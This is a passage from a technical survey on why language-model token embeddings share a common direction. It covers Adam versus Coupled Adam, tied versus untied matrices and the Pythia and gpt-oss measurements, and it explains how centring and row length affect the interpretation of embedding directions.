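Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, generalised the result. Let d_i be the factor by which an optimiser multiplies token i's running gradient m_i in one coordinate. Since the m_i average zero, the change in the mean is

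−η × Cov(d_i, m_i)

where the covariance is over the vocabulary. A token that hasn't occurred recently usually has a small push away from the common component of the final vectors and a large factor d_i, so the covariance isn't zero.

Kar trained a simple softmax classifier with 512 classes, 128 of which never occurred. SGD, Shampoo, Muon and Coupled Adam (described below) moved the mean output row by less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. Adam moved it by 0.66, Adafactor by 0.53 and Lion by 0.36. Models trained with Muon may still have the shift, because developers usually apply Muon only to the hidden layers and train the output matrix with AdamW.

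The optimiser may also help explain the mixed results for the cosine penalty. Gao and colleagues trained their language models with a form of SGD, and Zhang and colleagues used the same settings. With SGD, the output gradients should have produced little common shift for the penalty to remove. The translation models, trained with Adam, improved more clearly. The tasks differ in other ways, though, so this is only a plausible explanation.

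Rare tokens can gather in one region even if the mean token vector stays fixed, because common tokens can move the other way. Zhang and colleagues' plots show such a cluster in a recurrent model. So rare tokens can become similar to each other, as Gao and colleagues predict, without the whole vocabulary shifting.

Other models also show a link with frequency. Zhang, Li and Okumura (2024), in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, measured I(W) separately for common and rare tokens. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, it was 0.69 for the most common 30% of the vocabulary and 0.32 for the rarest 20%. In BART, which has an encoder and a decoder, it was 0.85 and 0.52. They also removed the mean and the ten most dominant directions from BART's token vectors before fine-tuning it to summarise text. This raised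 I(W) from 0.75 to 0.79 but did not improve the summaries, and with enough further training the altered vectors collapsed into a narrow cone, while BART's original vectors did not.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, works against a growing mean. Consistent with this, Kulkarni and colleagues found that output matrices had a much lower effective rank in models trained with less weight decay. Larger batches raised the effective rank. Neither change consistently improved the models' predictions, and Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that these measures reflect training choices more than performance.

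### Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's method, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's v with the average of v over the vocabulary. All tokens then have the same scaling factor in a given coordinate, so the output updates sum to zero again. They use Coupled Adam only for the token matrix and train the rest of the model with standard Adam.

They compared it with standard Adam in tied models. The results for small models are averages over three random seeds, and those for models with 1.3 billion parameters or more come from single runs.

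| Parameters, training tokens | I(W), Adam → Coupled | Relative mean length, Adam → Coupled | Loss, Adam → Coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 5B | 0.31 → 0.94 | 0.67 → 0.01 | 3.14 → 3.12 |
| 125M, 20B | 0.10 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 3.03 → 2.97 |
| 760M, 5B | 0.43 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.01 | 2.85 → 2.86 |
| 760M, 20B | 0.28 → 0.94 | 0.73 → 0.01 | 2.68 → 2.65 |
| 1.3B, 26B | 0.50 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.03 | 2.433 → 2.448 |
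| 1.3B, 105B | 0.40 → 0.82 | 0.43 → 0.09 | 2.278 → 2.277 |
| 2.6B, 52B | 0.51 → 0.86 | 0.40 → 0.06 | 2.257 → 2.273 |
| 2.6B, 210B | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.14 | 2.131 → 2.129 |

The geometry changes greatly in every row. This is strong evidence that Adam's separate scaling for each token causes most of the shift, because the two models in each comparison differ only in that scaling. The results also support the common-shift description. In all 13 of the paper's comparisons, I(W) under standard Adam is within 0.05 of e^(−‖μ‖), the value that a common shift alone would produce.

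The token vectors also matched human judgements of word similarity better. The average correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.57 in the 125M model after 20 billion tokens, and from 0.54 to 0.67 in the 2.6B model after 210 billion.

The benefits for prediction are much less clear. Coupled Adam lowered the loss by 0.06 in the 125M model with the most training, but the larger models did worse with it on the shorter runs and almost the same on the longer ones. Average accuracy on benchmark tasks changed by at most one percentage point.

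Even where the loss fell, the smaller shift may not be the reason, because Coupled Adam also gives common tokens larger steps relative to rare ones. Kar describes how Adam can bias a model against rare tokens. Adam's v is largest just after a rare token has appeared, which weakens the pull towards the final vector. It then shrinks while the token is absent, which strengthens the pushes away. In a simple model that predicts only token frequencies, training with Adam left rare tokens with too little probability, and Coupled Adam almost removed this bias. But with Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's smaller batches, the bias should be large only for tokens rarer than about one in two million, so removing it probably explains only part of the gain.

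Another experiment shows that I(W) and loss are only loosely related. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk multiplied Coupled Adam's steps for the token matrix by a constant, which they varied over a 32-fold range. After 20 billion tokens, I(W) in the 125M model ranged from 0.97 with the smallest steps to 0.01 with the largest, but the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. The relative mean length was never above 0.06, so the vectors didn't share a strong direction even when I(W) was 0.01. I(W) was low because the vectors had become very long, with an average length above 20.

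### The missing input gradients

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's derivation includes only the output gradients. These are the only gradients that the output matrix of an untied model receives, but a tied matrix also receives input gradients, which need not sum to zero. Even plain SGD can therefore move the mean of a tied matrix.

All of their models were tied, so their experiments give some idea of the size of this effect. When they trained the token matrix of the 125M model with SGD, the relative mean length after 20 billion tokens was only 0.02, where random starting vectors would give about 0.004. The input gradients evidently caused far too little drift in that run to explain the 0.82 under standard Adam.

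With Coupled Adam, the remaining shift grew with model size and training time, reaching 0.14 in the 2.6B model. The output updates cancel under Coupled Adam, apart from rounding, so the shift most likely comes from the input gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also suspect weight tying but did not test it. If they are right, training the same model with Coupled Adam and separate matrices should remove the shift from the output matrix.

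## Does tying make token vectors point the same way?

If Adam shifts the token vectors through their output gradients, it should also shift an untied output matrix, which receives the same kind of gradients. Weight tying, which researchers often list as a cause of anisotropy, might then only extend the shift to the input vectors.

A test of whether tying makes token vectors point the same way has to distinguish the input matrix, the output matrix and the hidden states (the residual-stream vectors at each layer). Otherwise, it is easy to compare a tied model's shared matrix with an untied model's input matrix and mistakenly attribute the whole difference to tying. It is also easy to draw conclusions about the token matrices from measurements of hidden states.

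The hypothesis is that using token vectors to produce the output shifts them in a common direction, with or without tying, and that a tied model's input vectors are shifted only because they come from the same matrix. If so, an untied model can have a strongly shifted output matrix and an input matrix with almost no shift. A tied model's shared matrix should be about as shifted as the output matrix of an otherwise identical untied model. If the shared matrix is clearly more shifted, tying itself causes some of the shift.

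### Pythia's two matrices

Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, measured how evenly token vectors spread across directions in the input and output matrices of the untied Pythia models. They used the ratio I(W), which is 1 for an even spread. The output matrices of the models with at least 410 million parameters scored between 0.73 and 0.82, whereas the best score in earlier work was 0.52. The input matrices were nearly even at every model size.

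Machina and Mercer suspect that the large Pythia models are so even because they have separate input and output matrices. They compared Pythia's output matrices with the shared matrices of tied models, including OPT-6.7B and Falcon-7B. This is the right comparison for testing whether tying adds to the shift, though the model families also differ in training data, architecture and settings.

The token vectors in the large Pythia models still share some shift. Using the approximation I(W) ≈ e^(−m) for a common shift of length m, scores of 0.82 and 0.73 correspond to shifts of 0.20 and 0.31, and a score of 0.52 to a shift of 0.65. Subtracting the mean made the large Pythia matrices almost perfectly even, which is consistent with a common shift. Their higher scores could also come partly from shorter rows, which raise I(W) without changing any directions. Average cosine similarity would rule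 this out because it doesn't depend on row length, but Machina and Mercer calculated it only for hidden states.

The two smallest Pythia models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, are untied, but their output matrices are strongly anisotropic, so tying isn't necessary for the effect. Their input matrices are nearly isotropic. Since the two matrices in each model come from the same training run and differ mainly in their role, this contrast is the best available evidence that the shift arises in the output role.

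The gradients may explain why the input rows don't come to point the same way. Output gradients push nearly all rows away from the same final vector, whereas an input row's gradient depends on how the layers use that token. The input rows start from evenly spread random values, and little in training pushes them in a common direction.

In Pythia-70M, the output matrix's I(W) fell sharply from its value at random initialization, recovered for a while, then began to fall again about a third of the way through training. The matrix ended up almost completely anisotropic. In Pythia-6.9B, I(W) declined gradually and settled at around 0.77. Both models were untied, so tying can't explain either the reversal in the small model or the difference between the two.

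Machina and Mercer offer a partial explanation. Once the final vectors share a direction, the updates that push token vectors away from them stop cancelling within a batch, so the matrix can shift quickly. In Pythia-70M, the average cosine similarity of the final vectors rose sharply in the middle third of training, but Machina and Mercer don't know what caused the rise.

Untying also doesn't guarantee an even output matrix in a large model. GPT-NeoX-20B, an earlier EleutherAI model, is untied and resembles Pythia in architecture, data and training. Its scores were the next best after those of the large Pythia models, but clearly worse. Machina and Mercer call this surprising and mention a later untied model from the LLM360 project with poor isotropy. They call for a controlled experiment to test whether untying is the cause.

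### Two classes of model

Guha surveyed more models. For each one, Guha calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of token vectors in the input matrix and summarised the results as

ε = μ + 2σ

Here μ is the average similarity (a single number, not the mean vector) and σ is the standard deviation. For random vectors with d entries, μ is about 0 and σ about 1/√d, so ε would be about 0.04 when d is 2,048. The 45 models fell into two classes, with ε either above 0.2 or below 0.1.

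| Design | ε above 0.2 | ε below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 12 | 3 |
| Untied | 2 | 28 |

Tied models are mostly small, so the pattern could reflect their shorter vectors rather than tying. Guha's list includes enough models with vectors of equal length to check this.

| Entries per vector | Tied models | Untied models |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Llama 3.2 1B: 0.28; Qwen2.5 3B: 0.21 | TinyLlama 1.1B: 0.06; Qwen3 30B-A3B: 0.06; Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B: 0.07 |
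| 2,560 | Qwen3 4B: 0.21 | Phi-2: 0.05 |
| 3,072 | Llama 3.2 3B: 0.29; Gemma 7B: 1.00 | Phi-3 mini: 0.06; MiniMax-M2: 0.08 |
| 3,584 | Gemma 2 9B: 0.40 | Qwen2.5 7B: 0.08 |

At each of these lengths, every tied model has a much higher ε than every untied one, so vector length alone does not explain the link between tying and ε. TinyLlama and Llama 3.2 1B are also close in total size.

However, it doesn't show that tying creates the overlap. In an untied model, Guha's main measurement covers only the input matrix, which should be nearly even under the hypothesis anyway. Guha also plotted the similarities within the output matrices of several untied models, and these looked noticeably different from those within the input matrices. Guha reports that tied matrices follow the output pattern, as one would expect if tying carries the geometry of the output role into the input.

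The three tied models with low ε are Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. Their vectors have between 3,840 and 5,376 entries, and every tied model with shorter vectors is in the high-ε class. Something related to size evidently matters among tied models, as it does among the untied Pythia models. The survey doesn't show which factor is responsible, because width, total size and training all change together.

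### The case of gpt-oss

The two untied models with high ε are OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, at 0.28, and gpt-oss-120B, at 0.23. Shravan measured the mean vector of each of six input matrices, and gpt-oss-120B was the outlier. Its mean vector has length 21.99, about 60 times that of Llama 3.2 1B. Shravan suggests that tying is part of the explanation, but lists gpt-oss-120B as tied when it is untied.

The parameter count contradicts this. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 1.16 billion parameters for the embedding and unembedding together. One matrix with 201,088 rows of 2,880 numbers has 0.58 billion, so there must be two separate matrices, and tying can't have made the mean vector so long.

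The length of the mean vector also overstates how much the tokens point the same way, because Shravan didn't divide it by the length of the rows. Shravan did report the average cosine similarity. When all rows have the same length, the square root of this average is the relative mean length (the mean vector's length divided by the row length), which the last column of the table gives.

| Model | Design | Length of mean vector | Average cosine similarity | Approximate relative mean length |
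|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | Tied | 2.18 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Tied | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Tied | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Untied | 21.99 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | Untied | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Untied | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

On this scale, gpt-oss-120B is not unusual. Its mean vector is long mainly because its rows are long, with lengths of roughly 100 if they are all about the same length. The three tied models have the highest average similarities, although Gemma 3 1B is barely above gpt-oss-120B.

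Shravan's figures also help explain why gpt-oss-120B is in Guha's high class. If μ is 0.05 and ε is 0.23, σ must be about 0.09, nearly five times what random vectors with the same number of dimensions would give. Most of the model's high ε therefore comes from a wide range of similarities, with some pairs of tokens very close and others pointing apart, rather than from a direction common to all tokens. The same calculation for Gemma 3 1B gives a σ of about 0.07. Guha's classes therefore mix two kinds of unevenness, and only a high μ is evidence of a common shift.

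### Self-attention and the hidden states

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) look for the cause inside the layers. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, they argue that self-attention itself tends to produce vectors with a shared direction. Self-attention takes the dot products of a query vector at one position with key vectors at others, and these determine how much information the first position takes from each of the others.

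The first models tested read characters or bytes, so they have no table of rare subword tokens at the input. All of them had clearly similar hidden states in at least one layer. Those that also predict characters or bytes, such as ByT5, seemed to have even higher similarities than the others. So rare subwords can't be the only cause of this similarity.

Anisotropy also occurs outside language models. In three families of speech transformers, the average cosine similarity between hidden states was at least 0.2 in every layer. Two of the four vision transformers tested showed little or no anisotropy, and most of the convolutional vision networks had evenly spread hidden states.

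Godey and colleagues added the same vector to all the inputs of a single untrained transformer block. The block's outputs were slightly more similar to one another than its inputs were, whatever the length of the added vector. A longer vector also made attention sharper, with each position taking most of its information from a few others. In checkpoints of BERT-style models, the average query and the average key came to point in the same or opposite directions as attention became sharper during training. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours sharp attention and that a shared direction helps to produce it. They acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

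All of this evidence concerns hidden states, and Machina and Mercer's measurements show that it doesn't automatically apply to the token matrices. In Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, hidden states in the middle layers are highly similar, but both token matrices are fairly even. The last layer and the final normalisation remove most of the similarity, and Pythia-6.9B's final vectors have an average cosine similarity of only 0.14. These results are compatible, although the titles of the two 2024 papers contradict each other.

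Self-attention could still contribute to the shift indirectly. Adam's uneven scaling moves the mean output row consistently one way only if the final hidden states share a direction. If self-attention creates that shared direction and the last layers don't remove it, the output rows will shift away from it. Self-attention and Adam would then produce the shift together, with or without tying.

### The final normalisation

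The final normalisation can remove a shared direction or add one. Layer normalisation adds the same bias vector b to every final vector, so if b is long compared with the gains, the final vectors have a strong common direction.

Machina and Mercer found that the large Pythia models had the smallest biases of all the models they tested, both in absolute terms and relative to the gains. Pythia-70M's bias grew as its output matrix became anisotropic, but in the larger models the bias stayed small while the gains increased. In the large models, the final normalisation made the vectors less similar than they were in the previous layer, contrary to what earlier work had assumed.

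The causation could run in either direction. A model that relies heavily on token frequency could use the bias to favour common tokens, and so develop both a long bias and a matching pattern in its output rows. Machina and Mercer make no causal claim about this correlation.

A common shift also doesn't require a bias. Llama 3.2 1B has no bias in its normalisation, but its token vectors still have an average cosine similarity of 0.13. The size of b may help explain differences between Pythia models, but it can't be the general cause of the shift.

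### Batch size and weight decay

Ordinary training settings can change the geometry substantially. Kulkarni and colleagues trained their 108 models, which have 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They varied the batch size from 32 to 512 sequences and set weight decay to 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. The average cosine similarity between output rows fell steadily as either batch size or weight decay increased. Among 28-million-parameter models with nearly the same loss, effective rank varied from about 40% to 80% of its maximum.

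Models trained on more tokens also had less similar output rows. But Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so these models were trained with larger batches, and batch size alone might account for the result.

Kulkarni and colleagues don't state whether the 108 models were tied, so their study can't show whether tying strengthens or weakens these effects. It does show that a difference between two model families is poor evidence about tying unless the families used the same batch size and weight decay. This is a problem for both Guha's survey and the comparison of Pythia with OPT and Falcon. Batch size doesn't explain the split within Pythia, however, because all the Pythia models used the same batch size.

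Kulkarni and colleagues also trained a 14-million-parameter model to match Pythia-14M, except that attention and the MLP ran one after the other instead of in parallel. Pythia-14M's effective rank dropped sharply late in training, and its loss got worse. The sequential model had neither problem. This suggests that small models don't have to collapse in this way and that the parallel layout may contribute. The layout can't cause the collapse on its own, since the larger Pythia models use it without collapsing.

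### Gradients that favour a few directions

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues proposed an explanation based on how training gradients are distributed in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (ICML 2026). They picture the vectors for related meanings as lying on a thin curved sheet in a space of many dimensions. If frequent tokens stay close to their usual positions, the sheet is almost flat around those positions. Gradients should then run mostly along the sheet, repeatedly strengthening the same few directions.

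Their measurements of input matrices support the first step in Pythia and SmolLM2. In checkpoints after early training, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions than rare ones did, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and distance. In two EuroBERT models, which fill in hidden words, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1.

To test the gradients, they found the directions along which hidden states from early in training varied most, then compared the gradient along those directions with the gradient along an equal number of perpendicular ones. In the middle layer of OLMo-1B, the squared gradient per dimension was about 59 times as large along the high-variance directions as along the perpendicular ones in the first 30% of training, and 22 times as large in the last 30%. Removing the high-variance directions usually made the gradients more evenly spread.

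The large ratios are weaker support than they appear. The gradient of a layer's weights is a sum of products, each combining an error signal with the layer's input vector, so gradients tend to be large in directions where the inputs vary a lot, even if the error signals are unrelated to the inputs. Bernas and colleagues chose their directions because the hidden states vary most along them, so some of the effect follows from the method.

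We also learn little from this test about a common shift, because Bernas and colleagues subtract an average from the hidden states before calculating the gradients. They study the unevenness that remains around that average. The pattern appears in both Pythia, which is untied, and SmolLM2, which is tied, so the mechanism, if real, doesn't depend on tying.

### Does this geometry predict performance?

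If anisotropy made models worse, developers would have a reason to untie the embeddings, whatever its cause. Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether three measures of the output matrix predict loss on held-out text. The table gives the rank correlations. A negative value means that models with a higher score tend to have a lower loss.

| Measure | Correlation with loss | After controlling for training settings |
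|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | −0.70 | −0.26 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| I(W) | −0.25 | −0.34 |

When the analysis controlled for model size, compute and training tokens, none of the three measures explained even another 0.5% of the variation in loss. Effective rank and cosine similarity look like good predictors only without those controls. The three measures were no more reliable for predicting performance after fine-tuning.

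Machina and Mercer's results fit this. As Pythia-70M's output matrix became anisotropic, its benchmark scores fell, but anisotropy and performance were essentially unrelated during the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B. A sudden collapse may mean that training is going wrong, but low effective rank alone doesn't. Kulkarni and colleagues' 14-million-parameter model also reached a low effective rank when they trained it with small batches and less text, and its loss didn't get worse.

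The geometry seems to matter more for quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, and for training stability. The 4-million-parameter models with weak weight decay had good losses despite a very low effective rank, but became much worse after quantisation. Stollenwerk and colleagues identify anisotropic output rows as an important reason why logits sometimes grow out of control during training. In their small-scale tests, keeping the mean output row at or near zero prevented this better than weight decay did, and about as well as directly limiting the size of the logits.

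### The comparison that would settle it

None of these studies compares the shift in tied and untied models that are otherwise identical. A decisive experiment would train both versions on the same text, in the same order and with the same settings, using several random seeds. It would then measure the relative mean length and average cosine similarity of the shared matrix and of both untied matrices. It would need to include models smaller and larger than Pythia-410M, because the Pythia results change so much around that size.

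If the shift comes only from using the vectors for output, the shared matrix should shift as much as the untied output matrix. A larger shift would mean that input gradients add to it, and a smaller shift would mean that they counteract it. Repeating the runs with Coupled Adam would isolate the contribution of the input gradients.

A quick first check would be to measure the mean of each embedding matrix in the OLMo-1B pair that Lopardo and colleagues studied. This would take minutes, though the two models aren't perfectly matched because their training text differed slightly. For now, the best indication comes from Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's tied models, where the input gradients added very little shift at 125 million parameters but may have added more in the larger models.

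## How a common offset and unequal lengths distort token readings

Adam tends to shift all of a model's output rows by a common vector, whether or not the embeddings are tied. This shift doesn't change the model's predictions, but it does change some of the measurements researchers use to match internal directions with tokens. Differences in row length affect other measurements.

### Why the softmax cancels the offset

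As before, split each output row into the mean row and the token's own part, u_j = μ + r_j. For a final vector h after normalisation, the logit is

z_j = h · μ + h · r_j

The first term is the same for every token. It multiplies every exponential in the softmax by exp(h · μ), which cancels:

p_j = exp(h · r_j) / (exp(h · r_1) + … + exp(h · r_V))

Subtracting μ from every row (centring) therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves this as a lemma and notes that the same holds for adding any other fixed vector to every row.

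The same holds for a direction v that a layer adds to the stream. Every token's score includes the same term v · μ, so the offset changes the sizes of the scores but not their order. If v points along μ, every raw score can be large even though v hardly alters the prediction. For this reason, TransformerLens, a popular library for analysing transformers, centres the unembedding by default in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module.

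Models that cap their logits are an exception. Gemma 2 replaces each logit z with 30 × tanh(z/30), which flattens for large values. Logits of 10 and 12 are 1.75 apart after capping. If we first add 20 to both, they are 0.80 apart after capping, so a common shift changes the probabilities, though not the tokens' order.

### Why cosine similarity does not ignore it

The cosine similarity of v with an output row is

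cos(v, u_j) = (v · μ + v · r_j) / (‖v‖ ‖μ + r_j‖)

The offset also changes the denominator here, by a different amount for each token. Suppose v = (1, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens whose mean row is (0, 3).

| Token | Row | Dot product | Cosine | Centred row | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | (2, 5) | 7 | 0.92 | (2, 2) | 4 | 1.00 |
| pepper | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.00 | (1, −2) | −1 | −0.32 |
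| rain | (−3, 3) | 0 | 0.00 | (−3, 0) | −3 | −0.71 |

Centring lowers every token's dot product with the final vector (1, 1) by 3, so the probabilities don't change and "salt" still ranks first with about 99%. However, the token nearest to the final vector by cosine changes from "pepper" to "salt". Cosines between tokens also change, with the one between "salt" and "pepper" falling from 0.92 to −0.32.

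Even after centring, the cosine can rank tokens differently from the dot product, and only the dot product gives the effect on the logits. With the earlier rows New = (1, 0), York = (0.8, 0.6) and city = (0, 1), the direction (1, 0.2) has its highest dot product with "New". After centring, York's row is short, at (0.2, 0.07), but it points almost exactly along the direction, so "York" has a cosine of 0.99 and "New" only 0.43.

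*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) centres Gemma 2B's output rows and also whitens them, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening suits a study of how tokens relate to one another, but it can change how tokens rank by their dot product with a direction, so the resulting list no longer shows which logits that direction raises.

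### How large the effect can be

In the 125-million-parameter model that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained on 20 billion tokens with standard Adam, the relative mean length was 0.82. To see what this implies for cosines, suppose all V rows have the same length ρ, and let m = ‖μ‖/ρ. The rows add up to Vμ, so the dot products of all pairs, including each row with itself, add up to V²‖μ‖². The V self-pairs contribute Vρ². Removing them and dividing by ρ² and by the number of remaining pairs gives the average cosine:

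(V²m² − V) / (V² − V) ≈ m²

For m = 0.82, the average cosine is 0.67. A cosine of 0.7 between two tokens in such a model is therefore barely above average and is almost no evidence about their meanings. In the same researchers' models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, m was between 0.40 and 0.45, which implies an average of 0.16 to 0.20. A fixed threshold for "similar" tokens can't work across models unless researchers centre the rows first.

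### Centring a shared matrix

In an untied model without capping, subtracting μ from the saved unembedding weights does not change the predictions. In a tied model, the same edit also changes the input vector of token i from e_i to e_i − μ. In the example above, "pepper" would enter the first layer as (1, −2) instead of (1, 1), and the layers were not trained on such inputs.

The change is the same for every token, so adding μ back to the stream at every position undoes it exactly. GPT-2 already adds a trained vector for each position, so adding μ to each of those vectors would be enough. Other models would need an extra bias vector or a separate copy of the original input matrix.

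For models with layer normalisation, TransformerLens also centres the input embedding, but here "centring" means subtracting from each token's vector the average of that vector's own entries. This edit is harmless because layer normalisation removes that average anyway, but it leaves nearly all of a common offset in place.

### Centring during training

Stollenwerk and colleagues proposed output embedding centring in January 2026 to stop logits from growing until training fails. One version, μ-centring, subtracts the mean output row after every training step. The other, μ-loss, adds 0.0001 × ‖μ‖² to the loss, which pulls the mean towards zero.

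The average logit equals h · μ, so a long mean vector that points along the final vectors, or against them, makes all the logits large in magnitude. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than numbers near zero. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, has no value between 128 and 129. Suppose one logit is 128.5 and ten others are 128. The first token should get 14.2% of the probability, but BF16 rounds its logit to 128, so it gets 9.1%.

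The researchers trained models at seven learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3, and calculated how far the loss was above its best value on average. A lower figure means that high learning rates did less damage. These are the results for models with 221 million parameters:

| Method | Untied | Tied |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.412 | 0.330 |
| Weight decay | 0.253 | 0.356 |
| z-loss (a penalty on softmax denominators far from 1) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
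| Capped logits | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| μ-loss | 0.056 | 0.058 |
| μ-centring | 0.061 | 0.066 |

The last three methods are too close to rank because chance partly determines when a run becomes unstable. Both versions of centring added less than 1% to training time.

The methods ranked in much the same order for tied models, even though μ-centring also shifts their inputs. Stollenwerk and colleagues describe this as subtracting an "effective bias term". Centring a tied model after training could disrupt it, but during training the layers can adapt to the small shift at each step.

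Removing the offset can stabilise training, even though it doesn't change the probabilities. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, attribute this to rounding. They show that, in exact arithmetic, centring a separate output matrix doesn't change the gradients either. The gradient passed back to h is the weighted average of the output rows minus the correct token's row, so the offset cancels.

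They then trained untied models with 28 million parameters and varied only the precision of the output layer. Models that stored and computed this layer in BF16 failed first, and those that stored its weights in 32 bits but computed in BF16 failed later. When the layer used 32 bits for both storage and computation, all five runs remained stable, although their logits still grew. This is strong evidence that rounding causes the failures, at least at the very high learning rate that Chen and colleagues used to provoke them.

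### How row length affects token lists

The size of a dot product grows with the length of the row, so when v has no particular connection with any token, the tokens with the longest centred rows will tend to have the highest and lowest scores. Which tokens these are depends partly on the optimiser. In the 125-million-parameter model, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that long rows tended to belong to rare tokens under standard Adam (a correlation of −0.66 between row length and token frequency) and to common tokens under Coupled Adam (0.77). They measured the rows before centring, so some of the negative correlation may come from the offset itself.

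In GPT-2 Small, many of the longest rows belong to tokens that are rare in the training text, including "glitch tokens" such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) examines how row length affects token lists for the model's 144 attention heads. It projects each output row onto the directions that a head reads or writes and ranks tokens by the length of the projection. The average correlation between projection length and row length was 0.73 for the original rows and 0.61 after centring. Centring the rows and then scaling them to length 1 reduced it to −0.15. Scaling without centring gave −0.39 but left the shared direction in place. The original rows had an average cosine of 0.52 with their mean.

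High scores for long rows aren't errors, because the model uses the same lengths when it predicts. A rare token at the top of a dot-product list really does gain the most in logit, but it may still have almost no chance of appearing. As a layer adds more of v, the probability of token j changes at the rate

p_j × (v · u_j − the average of v · u_k, weighted by p_k)

If a token has a probability of one in a billion, raising its logit by 5 still leaves its probability below one in six million. The formula also compares each token with those that are already likely, not with the average row, so a token can have a positive centred score and still lose probability.

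Common tokens can fill the lists for other reasons. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) describes a few dimensions of the final vector in Pythia-12B with unusually large activations. Common tokens tend to have larger unembedding entries in those dimensions, so a direction that uses those dimensions will favour common tokens regardless of its other components.

*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) found that some tokens, called hubs, were among the ten likeliest predictions in thousands of different contexts. Examples include "the" and the comma. These hubs were sensible predictions. On one dataset, Pythia-6.9B was right 39% of the time when its first choice was a hub and 28% of the time otherwise. But with other measures of distance between vectors, the paper also found hubs that were close to many vectors for no meaningful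 reason. A token that appears on the lists of many unrelated directions is therefore weak evidence about any one of them.

### Including the final normalisation

A direction's score must include the gains of the final normalisation. Researchers fold these gains into the unembedding by multiplying each row by them, entry by entry. *further comments*, a set of notes for TransformerLens users, derives this rule for any layer that follows a normalisation.

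Folding in the gains can change the order of a token list. In the example with "salt" and "rain", the direction (−1, 1) scores 6 with "rain" and 3 with "salt". After folding in gains of 0.2 and 1, "rain" scores 3.6 and "salt" scores 4.6, so "salt" comes first.

The bias gives each token a fixed score, which affects the logit lens on a whole stream vector but not the change that a single direction makes. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a correlation of 0.66 between this score and the logarithm of token frequency in GPT-2, so common tokens may appear on a logit-lens list because of the bias alone. However, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers, whereas the tuned lens gave them about the same average probability as the final layer.

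The division in the normalisation step doesn't change the order of v's scores. But if v makes up a large part of the stream, adding it also changes the divisor, and so changes the contribution of everything else. In that case it is safer to run the model with and without v and compare the logits.

### A procedure for reading a direction

The first five steps are the same for tied and untied models:

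1. Check whether the model ties its embeddings, which normalisation it uses and whether it caps its logits.
2. Make a 32-bit copy of the unembedding and multiply each row by the final gains, entry by entry. If the model uses layer normalisation, also subtract from v the average of its own entries. Skip that subtraction for RMS normalisation, which only rescales the vector.
3. Subtract the mean row from the copy and sort the tokens by their dot product with v. This gives the direction's direct effect on each logit, compared with the average token and before any capping.
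4. Sort the same rows by cosine similarity. A token that ranks high only by dot product probably owes its place to a long row.
5. Repeat both lists for some random or unrelated directions, and discount tokens that keep appearing.

In an untied model, the next step is to compare v with a centred copy of the input embedding W_E. This copy should leave out the final gains, because input rows enter the stream before the final normalisation. Cosine similarity is the better measure for this comparison. For example, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) points out that applying layer normalisation to GPT-2's token vectors evens out their lengths.

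In a tied model, the input list uses the same matrix, again centred and without the gains. If both lists use cosine similarity, they differ only because of how the final normalisation treats the rows and v, so a difference isn't evidence that v has a separate input or output role. The centred copy should be used in the running model only if the original matrix still supplies the inputs.

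## Telling input features from output features in tied and untied models

In a tied model, the logit lens can rank "Paris" first both for a direction that represents the word in the input and for one that predicts it, because the model uses the same matrix row to embed "Paris" and to compute its logit.

An untied model has two rows for "Paris", one in W_E and one in W_U, and they are nearly perpendicular. Guha therefore counts each token twice in an untied model, and once in a tied one, when estimating how many nearly perpendicular directions a model needs. A direction that copies the input row matches "Paris" in W_E but usually not in W_U, while a direction that directly raises the score of "Paris" matches it in W_U but usually not in W_E. Comparing the two lists of matching tokens can therefore help distinguish input features from output features, which a tied model's single list can't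 do.

An input feature for "Paris" responds to the word itself, while an output feature for "Paris" responds to contexts where the word is likely to come next, such as "The capital of France is". Both depend on the text in some way, so that dependence alone can't distinguish them.

### Why two lists may not settle it

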